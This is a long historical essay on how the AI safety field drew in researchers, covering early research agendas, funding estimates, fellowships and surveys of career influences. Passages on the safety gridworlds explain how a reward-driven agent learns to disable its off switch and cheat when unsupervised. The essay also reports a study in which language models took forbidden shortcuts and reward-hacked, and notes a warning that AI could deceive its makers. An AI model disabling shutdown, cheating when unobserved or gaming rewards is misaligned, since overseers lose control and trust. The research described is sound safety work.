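Advice of this kind reached people who already trusted 80,000 Hours or effective altruism. A doctoral student in machine learning who had never heard of either needed a research problem that a supervisor would accept. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) offered five such problems. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

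"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused on "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It mentioned the fear of superintelligent machines only briefly, and argued that accidents could be discussed usefully without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. A researcher who agreed with Andrew Ng that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars could therefore work on any of the paper's five problems without changing their mind.

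Amodei and colleagues illustrated the five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A year and a half later, DeepMind researchers built small test environments for four of them.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | A box that the program can push into a corner and never get out again |
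| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | A boat race with a loophole, and a tomato garden with a bucket |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because it can't ask about every object | None |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | An island surrounded by water that destroys the robot |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | A bridge over lava that moves after training |

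In the first two problems, the designer has given the robot the wrong goal. In scalable oversight, the designer knows the right goal, but it isn't practical to check the robot's behaviour very often. The last two can arise even when the goal is right, because the robot is still learning or has learned from too narrow a range of situations.

Amodei and colleagues' work on side effects shows how they turned a vague worry into research. A designer who has thought of the vase can penalise the robot for breaking it, but the office contains too many other things to list. The designer might instead penalise any change from how the room looked at the start, but then the robot would try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. A better idea is to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop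 it.

They also considered penalising the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. Empowerment, an existing mathematical measure of influence, captures how precisely an agent can control what happens next, but not how much the effects matter. If a robot can choose whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million homes, the choice counts as one bit of information, the same as choosing whether to switch on a lamp. A penalty on influence could even encourage the robot to smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

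None of these proposals solved the problem, but each included a formula, an explanation of how it failed and something to try next. Machine learning researchers are used to turning such material into papers. The proposals also let people who were worried about extinction do safety research within an ordinary academic career.

### An off switch on a small board

The DeepMind environments made several of these ideas easy to test. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, on which a program moves one cell at a time. In several of them, the program earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A separate score, hidden from the program, measures what the designers want.

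One of the environments has an off switch. The shortest path to the goal crosses a cell where the program has a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck until the episode ends, which represents somebody turning it off. A longer path passes a button that disables the switch.

Suppose that the short path takes 10 steps and the long one, which disables the switch first, takes 20. On the short path, the program scores 40 if it gets through but about −100 if it gets stuck, because it loses a point for each of the 100 steps. The short path therefore averages about −30, while the long one guarantees 30. A program that learns only from its points will learn to disable the switch, even without any wish to survive. The hidden score ignores the episodes in which the program gets stuck, so the extra steps of the detour only lower it.

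Another environment tests whether a program behaves differently when nobody is watching. A supervisor is present half the time, and when it is, the program loses 30 points for taking a forbidden short cut. When the supervisor is absent, there is no penalty for the short cut, but the hidden score still drops by 30 points. This is a very small version of Bostrom's machine that is helpful only while it depends on people.

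The environments tested eight problems, including two that "Concrete Problems" had not listed, the off switch and the absent supervisor. They left out scalable oversight because it was too hard to represent on a grid. This omission is important because checking the work of a system that knows more than its supervisor is close to the centre of the worry about extinction.

Researchers are still using the environments. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted them into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the goal. All four came close to the highest possible score in two of the robustness tests, where the visible reward matches what the designers want. They did worse in tests where the visible reward differs from what the designers want. All four took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

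In the boat race, a program earns points for moving onto arrows around a track, and it can collect the same points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells, even after its reasoning mentioned that it was going back and forth. The paper treats this as reward hacking, but it looks at least as much like confusion as cheating, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track as intended and earned more visible points, averaging 24 to GPT-5-mini's 9.

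The same Qwen model got an excellent hidden score in the off-switch test, but only because it treated the cell marked "I", for interruption, as an object to collect and moved straight into it. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, and the gap between the two scores grew. They tested models well behind the best of 2026, so we can conclude little about the strongest systems from the results. But two academics could still get new findings from a nine-year-old set of tests, as DeepMind's researchers had hoped.

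### How much money, and how many posts

A convinced reader also needed someone to pay them. The best estimate of the field's spending at the time is in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar's guest post for AI Impacts. He counted all or the relevant share of the budgets of organisations that said they were trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. The figures are in millions of dollars.

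| Year | Technical research | Strategy | Total, including ethics and outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 2.35 | 0.93 | 3.28 |
| 2016 | 4.66 | 1.50 | 6.56 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 5.66 | 2.14 | 9.09 |

In 2014 almost all of this money went to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, many of them small academic projects with grants from the Future of Life Institute.

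There were still very few jobs. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, the largest group in the field. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined. Farquhar thought OpenAI and Google Brain had between half and one and a half. Four of the best-known employers therefore had about a dozen technical researchers, so a single good applicant could make a visible difference.

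The totals exaggerate how fast the field grew. Farquhar had no salary data from AI companies, so he guessed how much time their researchers spent on safety and valued it at $300,000 a year per full-time researcher. In his figures, a researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI cost about ten times as much after the move, though the field had gained no one. He noted that several important researchers had recently moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI.

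The totals also leave a lot out. Farquhar did not count computer scientists who worked on checking and controlling software for other reasons, or anyone working on short-term AI policy. The 2017 forecast omitted the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants and a research centre that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was planning in Montreal. A second version of the forecast came to $10.5 million. Most of the difference from the first version was a guess at the budget of an organisation that taught reasoning skills to people in the field.

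Open Philanthropy's grants soon made the forecast look small. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, told an audience of effective altruists that the funder's senior staff were spending a lot of their time on AI risk. Apart from its large grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to Bengio's institute in 2017 and about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. Research groups at Stanford and Berkeley received well over $1 million each. Universities would spend this money over several years, mainly on students and researchers, so it paid for posts that did not exist when Farquhar made his estimate.

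Farquhar warned that slow hiring could hold back spending at the new centres. He also saw no clear way for people to enter policy and strategy work, and suggested that a university might set up a PhD or master's course. The training programmes that followed were mostly shorter than a degree, and most were outside universities.

### Courses, camps and fellowships

The first AI Safety Camp took place in 2018. Participants formed small teams, worked on a research question online and then met to finish it. The camp helped them and the organisations that might later hire them judge whether they suited the work, with less commitment than a PhD. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter the same year. His summaries of new papers let newcomers follow the field without searching through forums and personal blogs.

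The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship funded doctoral students in machine learning. It chose seven in 2018 and ten in 2020, when more than 380 applied, an acceptance rate below 3 per cent. 80,000 Hours claimed that the field was short of researchers, but that did not mean most applicants could expect a job. An organisation can turn away hundreds of people and still fail to find the ones it wants, especially when it has few senior staff to supervise beginners.

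Two later programmes tried to teach far more people. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of a course in Cambridge, runs online courses in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator. By its own count it has taught several thousand people. MATS, which began in late 2021, pairs people who are ready to do research with established researchers for several months. It pays a stipend, so participants no longer need savings or a separate grant to try the work.

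MATS reported in 2025 that about 80 per cent of its earlier participants were working in AI safety, based on its own count, largely from their public profiles. The programme therefore seems to pick people who stay in the field, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them entered it because of MATS. Places are competitive, and many successful applicants have already done some research or taken a course. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative.

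80,000 Hours (2020) made similar claims about its own influence in the introduction to a podcast episode, writing that arguments about AI had motivated "lots of career changes" and millions of dollars of donations. The guest, Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute, supported the field's growth but thought that nobody had examined its classic arguments closely enough.

More recently, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* reported that the organization had helped over 1,000 people move into this work. That is more than ten times as many as Wiblin thought were in the whole field in 2017. But the count could include people who changed career after one conversation as well as people who were already applying for safety jobs, and only the first group might owe the change to 80,000 Hours.

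## What do researchers say drew them in, and how far can their answers be trusted?

To count the careers it has changed, an organisation has to ask people what influenced them, and it usually has a reason to hope for a large number. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, begins with a request for listeners to report how the organisation had helped them. Wiblin explained that donors needed to know it had changed people's careers, and that 80,000 Hours wouldn't exist if it couldn't find such stories.

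Many researchers have described their route into the field at greater length. Some read an argument, accepted it and changed direction, but others had known the argument for years before they acted on it.

### How people tell it

The guests on that episode, Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, had both left doctoral programmes to become engineers on machine learning teams. Ziegler wanted to help shape the development of AI and had always liked building things. He spent six weeks preparing for a job interview. He read one or two papers a day from a list of 50 important ones and rebuilt a handful of the programs they described, sometimes coding for twelve hours at a stretch. He got the job, and MIRI also offered him one.

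When Wiblin asked Olsson why she had chosen AI, she first described a lifelong interest in minds and machines. She had found her doctorate in computational neuroscience solitary and slow, and had expected that returning to software would mean a dull job at a company she didn't care about. Her wish for faster work with other people would be easy to miss in a survey about influential books. Olsson also warned listeners who had come to the subject through *Superintelligence* that its examples were far removed from researchers' daily work.

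Ethan Perez's story is closer to the familiar pattern. According to 80,000 Hours' short profile *Ethan Perez*, he was studying computer science when he found the organisation's list of the world's most pressing problems. He then read *Superintelligence* and found its case about the long-term effects of AI compelling. He was also re-examining his religious faith and wasn't sure that such distant effects should decide his career, so he talked to an adviser at 80,000 Hours. He took an internship at an AI institute in Quebec. He later considered leaving to start a robotics company with a friend, but after a last-minute call with an adviser he decided to get more research experience and a PhD.

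David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, believes he was the second person ever to go into AI largely because he feared human extinction. In 2007 a fellow student persuaded him that AI would be the most important event in human history, but Krueger assumed it was about a century away and saw no sign that anyone knew how to build it. He had also come across arguments about AI taking over and thought they were pretty good. In late 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Krueger's estimate fell to a couple of decades, and Hinton's results made those arguments urgent. By the end of an afternoon he knew he had to join a deep learning group.

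*Superintelligence* came out after Krueger had started his master's degree in Montreal, so it can't be what drew him in. He remembers that it got his colleagues talking. One email discussion in his research group ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Yoshua Bengio, who thought at the time that people were worried because they read too much science fiction. A count of career changes would miss this effect of the book, because everyone in the discussion already worked in AI.

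Reading alone did not persuade Julia Wise, whose job was building the effective altruism community, to take the danger of AI seriously. She read a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011 and could see how a badly designed AI might end everything. But she was committed to global health and didn't want a rival for its funding. Giving money to MIRI, whose work she didn't understand, seemed to be the only way to help, and the people who worried about AI all seemed to be Californian men in technology. In 2017 a colleague who had once worked at MIRI, a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit whom Wise thought of as one of her own people, became alarmed about how soon powerful AI might arrive. Wise then began to take the danger seriously.

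Wise did not change jobs, but she became more willing to donate to AI safety and began encouraging other people to consider working on catastrophic risks. Looking back, she thinks group identity had driven her earlier view more than logic had. She also mentions that by 2017 there were more projects she could understand, especially in policy, and that having children had made her feel strongly that they should live long lives.

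A member of a London effective altruism group took even longer. In the summer of 2017, a DeepMind researcher told him that AI able to do anything a person can do was coming soon, but he didn't really believe it. The following summer he listened to *Superintelligence* and thought it sounded like science fiction, although its arguments began to trouble him over the next few weeks. Then a friend reassured him that experts expected powerful AI to take at least 40 more years, which is close to what Grace and colleagues had found. He didn't feel dread on most mornings until early 2023, after rapid advances at OpenAI, and that June he organised an event on AI governance for about 70 people. He admits that his memory is imperfect, but if the order is right, nearly five years passed between the book and the event.

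Few stories like these center on anything published in 2017. One that comes close is *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a personal blog post prompted by a *New York Times* article about the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg. The article quoted Oren Etzioni, who told an audience that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not AI researchers. The post argues that the two sides needed people who could do safety research within machine learning, and it recommends work such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". The quarrel led at least this one reader to think about what the field needed, but the post doesn't mention a change of career, and its author already knew the technical papers.

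### Eleven researchers

An interviewer at Nonlinear, a small effective altruism organisation, asked eleven people how they had entered AI safety. All of them knew of effective altruism or the "rationalist" community that had grown up around LessWrong, and most were active in at least one.

| Researcher | Reading in the story | Other steps and influences |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Knew of AI safety at college | Five years as a data scientist, then a MIRI summer programme and a grant |
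| Alex Turner | Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction in 2016, *Superintelligence* in 2017 | Changed his PhD topic and his supervisor |
| Vael Gates | None named | Met the ideas through Russell's centre at Berkeley |
| Justin Shovelain | Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list, around 2003 | Left a PhD after joining a MIRI fellowship |
| William Saunders | Early rationalist and effective altruist writing | Learned machine learning at Google, then joined a MIRI summer programme |
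| Ondrej Bajgar | Urban's *The AI Revolution* | Worked at IBM and attended AI conferences |
| Dan Hendrycks | Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* | An acquaintance suggested AI instead of financial trading |
| Ethan Perez | 80,000 Hours, and a paper on AI systems that debate each other | Enjoyed his first machine learning project |
| Stephen Casper | *Superintelligence* | University effective altruism club |
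| Scott Emmons | Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, *Superintelligence*, 80,000 Hours | An ethics course |
| Ramana Kumar | LessWrong, from 2008 | A MIRI workshop and a research grant |

Nearly every interviewee mentioned reading. Three named *Superintelligence* as especially important to their decision, and three named 80,000 Hours. But the interviewer warned that the eleven interviewees were not a random sample and that survivorship bias affects such stories, because the people available to interview are the ones who stayed.

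Turner's story supports the suspicion that the 2017 recruits were often acting on older texts. Bostrom's book was three years old when it convinced Turner that AI safety was a big problem. Of the readings in the table, only 80,000 Hours' advice, which the organisation was constantly updating, might have been new in 2017.

Urban's posts convinced Bajgar that AI was enormously important, so he taught himself machine learning, though not safety, and took a job at IBM working on programs that understand text. He became worried only gradually, when he went to the big AI conferences and saw the field moving quickly with little attention to long-term effects. Although Urban's second post had "Extinction" in its title, Bajgar seems to have taken from it mainly that AI was the thing to work on.

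The two accounts of Perez's career also differ. Nonlinear's interviewer does not mention *Superintelligence* or the calls with an adviser. In that version, Perez was looking for a useful way to apply his skills, found 80,000 Hours' suggestion of machine learning research, and moved further towards safety during his PhD, particularly after reading the paper on debate. In 80,000 Hours' version, the idea of debate had already inspired him when he took the internship. Both accounts are short, and both could be accurate. But someone counting influences would include *Superintelligence* only if they used 80,000 Hours' account.

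### What a funder found when it asked

To learn which efforts were bringing useful people into the work it funded, Open Philanthropy ran a survey between September and November 2020. It surveyed people who did, or were interested in doing, what its staff called "longtermist priority work", which included AI safety, preventing engineered pandemics and growing effective altruism itself. Rose (2021) reports in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* ("EA/LT" stands for effective altruism and longtermism) that many respondents were young and a large group had no settled plans, so the survey did not cover only AI safety researchers.

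Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they had come to rate much more highly since mid-2017, and nobody could volunteer to take part. As a guide, advisers were to recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person from being barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offering each $200 to fill in a form that probably took about three hours, and 217 replied.

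The response rate was 90 per cent, so people who didn't answer can have caused little bias, but the choice of whom to invite could still have skewed the results. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy reported that 44 per cent of respondents took their first degree at one of 15 leading universities, compared with about 15 per cent of effective altruists in a much larger survey. Someone who read *Superintelligence* alone in a small town and quietly joined a software company's safety team had little chance of being invited.

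Rose and a colleague, Claire Zabel, asked about influence in several ways. They first asked people to think back to their teenage years and list anything that had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with classmates or siblings of similar ability. Each person then chose the four most important factors, which produced 867 answers, ranging from named organisations to "my mom". A little under half were clearly connected to effective altruism or related ideas.

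Next, respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" earned one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, and the three "hindered" options subtracted the same amounts. A book that helped one person a lot scored the same as a book that slightly helped ten people. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" at most three times. They then named their top three influences from the list.

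Rose divides the credit in two ways. The first covers only the 34 items on the list and combines several measures. The second uses each person's four most important factors and also counts direct contact with particular people, such as advice from a friend.

| | Items on the list only | With direct personal contact added |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Particular people | Not included | About 30% |
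| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | About 15% |
| Groups and discussion forums | 10–20% | About 10% |

80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and Bostrom's institute did well on nearly every measure. So did the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, each of whom seems to have mattered more to the respondents than some organisations did. Urban's blog was not on Rose and Zabel's list. It came closest to being an influence they had overlooked, but only a few people said it had been important to them.

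The 15 per cent for writing is a share of only the answers that named a particular person, organisation, group or piece of writing of the kinds Rose counted, which were about 38 per cent of the 867 answers. Writing therefore made up roughly 6 per cent of all the answers, or about 50 mentions among 217 people. Even if nobody named more than one text, fewer than a quarter of respondents put a particular author or work among the four things that had mattered most.

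This is partly a result of how Rose sorted the answers. 80,000 Hours counts as an organisation, although many people knew it mainly through its website, and an article that led someone to its coaching would add to the organisation's score. University groups also often discuss set readings. If all of this counted as writing, the share for writing would be larger, perhaps much larger.

The answers also depended on how Rose asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the two measures based on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when people had to think of influences for themselves. Local groups rose from fourth or seventh place to first or equal first. In a sample of 50 forms that Open Philanthropy checked closely, about one person in five contradicted themselves by naming an organisation, work or group among the most important factors in their lives, then leaving it out of their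 top three on the list and choosing another that they hadn't mentioned before.

Rose suspected that people who are asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy, a major funder, would read their answers with their names attached. Rose advised readers mostly to ignore Open Philanthropy's own ranking, but this knowledge could also have led respondents to give higher scores to organisations it funded.

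The funder also had advisers give each respondent a weight, a guess at how much good that person's career would do. Rose calculated most results both with and without these weights. OpenAI scored far higher with the weights, because its employees tended to have high ones and to say that their employer had helped them. The weighted results would be useful to a funder who trusted the guesses, but they are less useful for finding out what draws people in, because they count some people's memories many times more heavily than others'.

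### Where people first heard of it

The results differ for the question of how respondents first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as Bostrom's on existential risk. Open Philanthropy reports that a friend, partner or other personal contact was involved in some way in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36 per cent. Most of the others seem to have found the ideas by themselves, on a website or in a book, or in a class or at a group's event. No one person had introduced more than two respondents.

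Urban's blog introduced a surprising number of people, half as many as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks members to pledge part of their income to charity. Some of them came through one of his posts on superintelligence, and others through his post on careers, which links to 80,000 Hours. School and university classes, nearly all in philosophy, introduced more people than Bostrom's work did.

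The median year of first contact was 2015, so at least half of these people had met the ideas by the end of that year, before the 2017 writing existed. However, Rose and Zabel had been looking for people who had become prominent since then. Rose thinks people usually took two to four years to go from first hearing about the ideas to doing work an adviser would notice. That delay fits the stories of Wise and the London cyclist, who learned the arguments well before they acted.

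Together, the two sets of answers suggest that reading often starts people toward the field but is seldom enough on its own. An early survey of effective altruists suggests the same. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* reports that 126 people had first heard of the movement from friends, but 237 said personal contact was important in getting them into it. Many must have first read or heard about effective altruism elsewhere, and then met someone who made it seem like something they could join.

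### The later survey

The same team at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people. Asya Bergal published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The table shows the share of people who named each influence, without prompting, among the four most important to their careers.

| Influence | People | Share |
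|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

These six authors received 101 mentions. Some people probably named more than one of them, so between 37 and 101 of the 329 people (11 to 31 per cent) named at least one. The upper figure is higher than the number who named a university group. But MacAskill and Singer are best known for writing about charity and ethics, so not all of this reading was about AI. Only 12 people named Bostrom, nine years after *Superintelligence* was published.

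Sixty per cent of respondents named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. She takes this as evidence that deliberate efforts to bring people in have large and fairly predictable effects, but warns that her team had found some respondents through those same programmes and that people may have had the funder in mind as they answered. She also has an interest in the conclusion, because she encourages readers in her article to take jobs in recruitment and training, and her team gave more than $150 million for such work in 2025. She was open about all of this, and the bias clearly runs towards overstating the programmes' influence.

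Bergal also asked several people for their stories and then for the influences they thought most important. She had the AI model Claude summarise the stories. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and began safety research in 2022. His list of the most important influences included people who already took AI safety seriously, a training programme, and a personal grant, but not the book. He had worried about money and a stable career, but "there was no excuse anymore" once he had the grant.

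Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* story at 14 and found effective altruism through it. Years later at Cambridge, he still expected to go into finance, and AI safety seemed weird and vague to him. On a call with 80,000 Hours, he realised he had been trying to become certain about a lifelong career when he could just gather information. The adviser also put him in touch with people in the field, including some he knew but hadn't had the nerve to contact. He turned down a trading firm to spend a year on AI safety internships.

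Nanda mainly doubted whether AI safety was a real job he could do, and a better argument for the danger would not have settled that. Adam Kaufman had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it wouldn't come in his lifetime, until language models kept improving while he was at Harvard. He was also in a reading group there full of people who planned to work on the problem, and most of his close friends came from it. It would be hard for him to say how much the models' progress and the group each contributed.

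Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving gave an unusually precise answer. She thought friends at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had perhaps led her to take it seriously six months sooner. Many influences may work like this. If a book or a friend led someone to enter the field a year earlier than they otherwise would have, it should be credited with a year of work rather than a whole career.

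### Effective altruists in general

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs a much larger survey, open to anyone in the effective altruism movement. Its respondents include people who donate to malaria charities as well as people who fear AI, so it is better evidence about the movement as a whole than about the many AI safety recruits who came from it.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 80,000 Hours had introduced 17 per cent of the people who joined effective altruism in each of 2018 and 2019, nearly double its share over all years, while LessWrong had become less important. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that the top two sources for people who joined in 2020 were personal contacts, at 17.1 per cent, and 80,000 Hours, at 16.5 per cent. Podcasts introduced 15.2 per cent, compared with only about 3 per cent of those who had joined before 2017. The podcast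 people named was usually the writer Sam Harris's. The usual way in can change within a few years, so a finding about one group of recruits may not apply to the next.

Poverty was the most popular cause in an early round of the survey. By 2022, according to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, AI risk and global poverty had the highest ratings, and the rating for AI risk had risen in recent years. Some people must have changed their minds, as Wise did, but the average could also have risen because newcomers were more worried about AI or because people who disliked the new emphasis had left.

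Nobody has a list of all effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says that its researchers don't know how under-represented each group is and can only test how much the results would change under different assumptions.

### Why the answers can mislead

The most serious gap in this evidence is that it leaves out people who read the same things and did something else. Rose called the 2020 results data about "success stories". They include almost no one who started towards the work and gave up, or whom the movement put off. Even among those who stayed, items connected with the rationalist community drew more negative reactions than the rest, so some of the missing people probably left because of them.

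This gap makes it impossible to work out what a book achieved. Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 1,000 students already find the future of AI fascinating, and 80 of them read *Superintelligence* because of that interest. Of the other 900 students, 120 read it. One in ten of the fascinated students goes into AI safety, whether or not they have read the book, and none of the other students do.

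| | Read the book | Enter the field | Did not read it | Enter the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already fascinated | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Not fascinated | 120 | 0 | 780 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 8 | 800 | 2 |

Suppose the book has no effect on whether students enter the field, but eight of the ten who do have read it. Four per cent of readers become researchers, compared with 0.25 per cent of other students, so readers are 16 times as likely to do so. A survey of the ten researchers would find that 80 per cent had read the book, and several might sincerely say that it had changed their lives.

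Real readers surely differ from these students, and Turner's account of dropping his research topic after reading Bostrom is hard to explain if the book had no effect on him. But we can't use surveys of researchers to estimate how often the book had such an effect, because they include only people who entered the field.

Rose noted that respondents may want to seem to have always been sympathetic to effective altruism, and may overestimate how much their younger selves agreed with their current views. A book is also much easier to remember than a gradual change in what one's friends find normal. Wise's account is valuable partly because she describes unflattering reasons, such as thinking that the people who worried about AI weren't her sort. Most people would leave such reasons off a funder's form, even if they were aware of them.

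Another problem with the percentages is that several influences may each have been necessary. Perez might never have read *Superintelligence* if he hadn't found 80,000 Hours, and he might not have done a PhD without the later call. If all three were necessary, each would get 100 per cent of the credit for his career, for a total of 300 per cent. Rose's method requires the shares to add up to 100 per cent. That may help a funder compare grants, but a 15 per cent share for writing doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the recruits would have come without it.

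### How much credit the writing can bear

Writing about AI risk probably deserves a lot of credit for drawing researchers in, though any single text probably deserves little. Most of the 217 people in the 2020 survey first encountered the ideas without a friend's help. Without the writing, there would also have been far fewer friends and groups to persuade people. Wise's colleague, for example, had once worked at MIRI, which Yudkowsky had promoted through his essays, and the university groups used reading lists.

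Individual texts are easier to replace. Stuart Russell had begun warning about AI in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* came out, and he, Tegmark and Stephen Hawking published an article on the danger a few months before the book. If Bostrom had never finished it, some of its readers would have come across the argument elsewhere, perhaps later and in a weaker form. Urban, who drew heavily on Bostrom, might have written something quite different.

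Texts from 2017 deserve even less credit, at least for winning people over. Most respondents in 2020 had met the ideas before 2017, and hardly anyone mentions press coverage of Musk. The career guides published that year deserve more credit because they addressed doubts like Nanda's about whether there was a job to do and how to get it. In the surveys, most of the credit for this would go to 80,000 Hours as an organisation.

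Funding and AI progress may explain more of the field's growth than the survey results suggest. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million for AI safety, more than 40 times what all donors had given in 2017, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Better arguments could have drawn more applicants for the few jobs that existed in 2017, but only funders and employers could create more jobs. People rarely name a field's total funding as an influence, though, because they see only the grant or the job offer.

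Krueger, Kaufman and the London cyclist all knew the argument before it felt urgent to them, and each describes AI visibly improving in between. Without the argument, they might have seen that progress only as exciting technology, as Bajgar did at first, even though all three might say the progress persuaded them.

### A study that could settle it

An experiment with free books would measure the effect directly. University groups already give books away, so a group could invite students to request one on AI risk, send it to a random half of them, and find out five or ten years later where everyone worked. Students who request a book are more interested than average, but chance would decide who got one, so any difference between the halves would be due to the free copy. Some students who weren't sent the book would buy or borrow it anyway, which would make its effect look smaller.

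The study would have to be large because so few people enter the field. If 1 per cent of students would go into AI safety without the book and 2 per cent with it, researchers would need about 2,300 students in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. If the book doubled a rate of one in a thousand, they would need about 23,500 in each half. They could instead measure an earlier step, such as applying to a training programme, which more people take and which happens sooner, but many applicants never get a job in the field.

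The same method would work for career advice. If 80,000 Hours had more suitable applicants than it could advise, it could choose among them by lottery, then follow both those it advised and those it didn't. Comparing the two groups would show whether a call changes what people do or mostly reaches people who would have done the same anyway.

The best evidence about the readers of 2015 and 2017 would be what they wrote at the time, since it is too late to run an experiment on them. Thousands of people have applied for coaching, grants and courses, and many such application forms ask about plans and reasons. Applicants answered before anyone knew how their careers would turn out, and the files should include people who were rejected, lost interest or went to work on something else.

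## How did people recruited by these worries come to work inside AI companies?

Farquhar estimated that at the end of 2016 MIRI had at least as many technical safety researchers as DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain combined. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after finishing university in 2019. In the summer of 2022 he warned a group in Berkeley that AI might learn to deceive its makers, and guessed that it would kill people once it believed it could. Few people noticed his warning. He now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

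La Nación's *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Washington Post* article, tells his story as part of the rise of a community once on the edge of the technology industry. Over ten years, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on universities, non-profits, grants and fellowships, which brought talent into technology companies and politics. Hubinger's listeners in 2022 were on one of those fellowships. This funding explains why there were more qualified applicants, but the same donors also paid for jobs at non-profits and universities, so the applicants must have had other reasons for choosing companies.

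### What the companies could offer

Companies had the systems that safety researchers wanted to study. In 2017 anyone with an ordinary computer could test a learning program in DeepMind's small grid environments. A few years later, the behaviour that worried people was appearing in language models that only a handful of companies could afford to train. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. MATS gives each fellow $12,000 for computing during its twelve-week programme, which pays for plenty of experiments on small models but not for training one like GPT-4. Outsiders can usually question a company's model, but they often can't look inside it, compare it with earlier versions or try training it differently.

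Companies paid much better than most non-profits and often gave employees shares. They could also hire people faster than universities could train them. Daniel Ziegler got his job at OpenAI after six weeks of preparation, while his doctorate might have taken six years. Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", has no university degree. He started doing machine learning research independently and eventually got an internship at Google Brain.

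Researchers who wanted influence also had a reason to join AI companies. These companies decide when to release a model and how thoroughly to test it first, and their employees may be able to affect those decisions.

80,000 Hours encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies. Its advice for technical researchers listed DeepMind and OpenAI alongside academic centres such as Bostrom's institute and Russell's group at Berkeley. It thought engineers who understood the danger could make a company's culture more careful, and that they would be useful even on teams that did not work on safety, especially if they later became managers. This advice gave worried readers a respectable reason to take an ordinary job making AI more powerful, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether someone took the job for that reason or for the salary.

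### DeepMind's safety group and the founding of OpenAI

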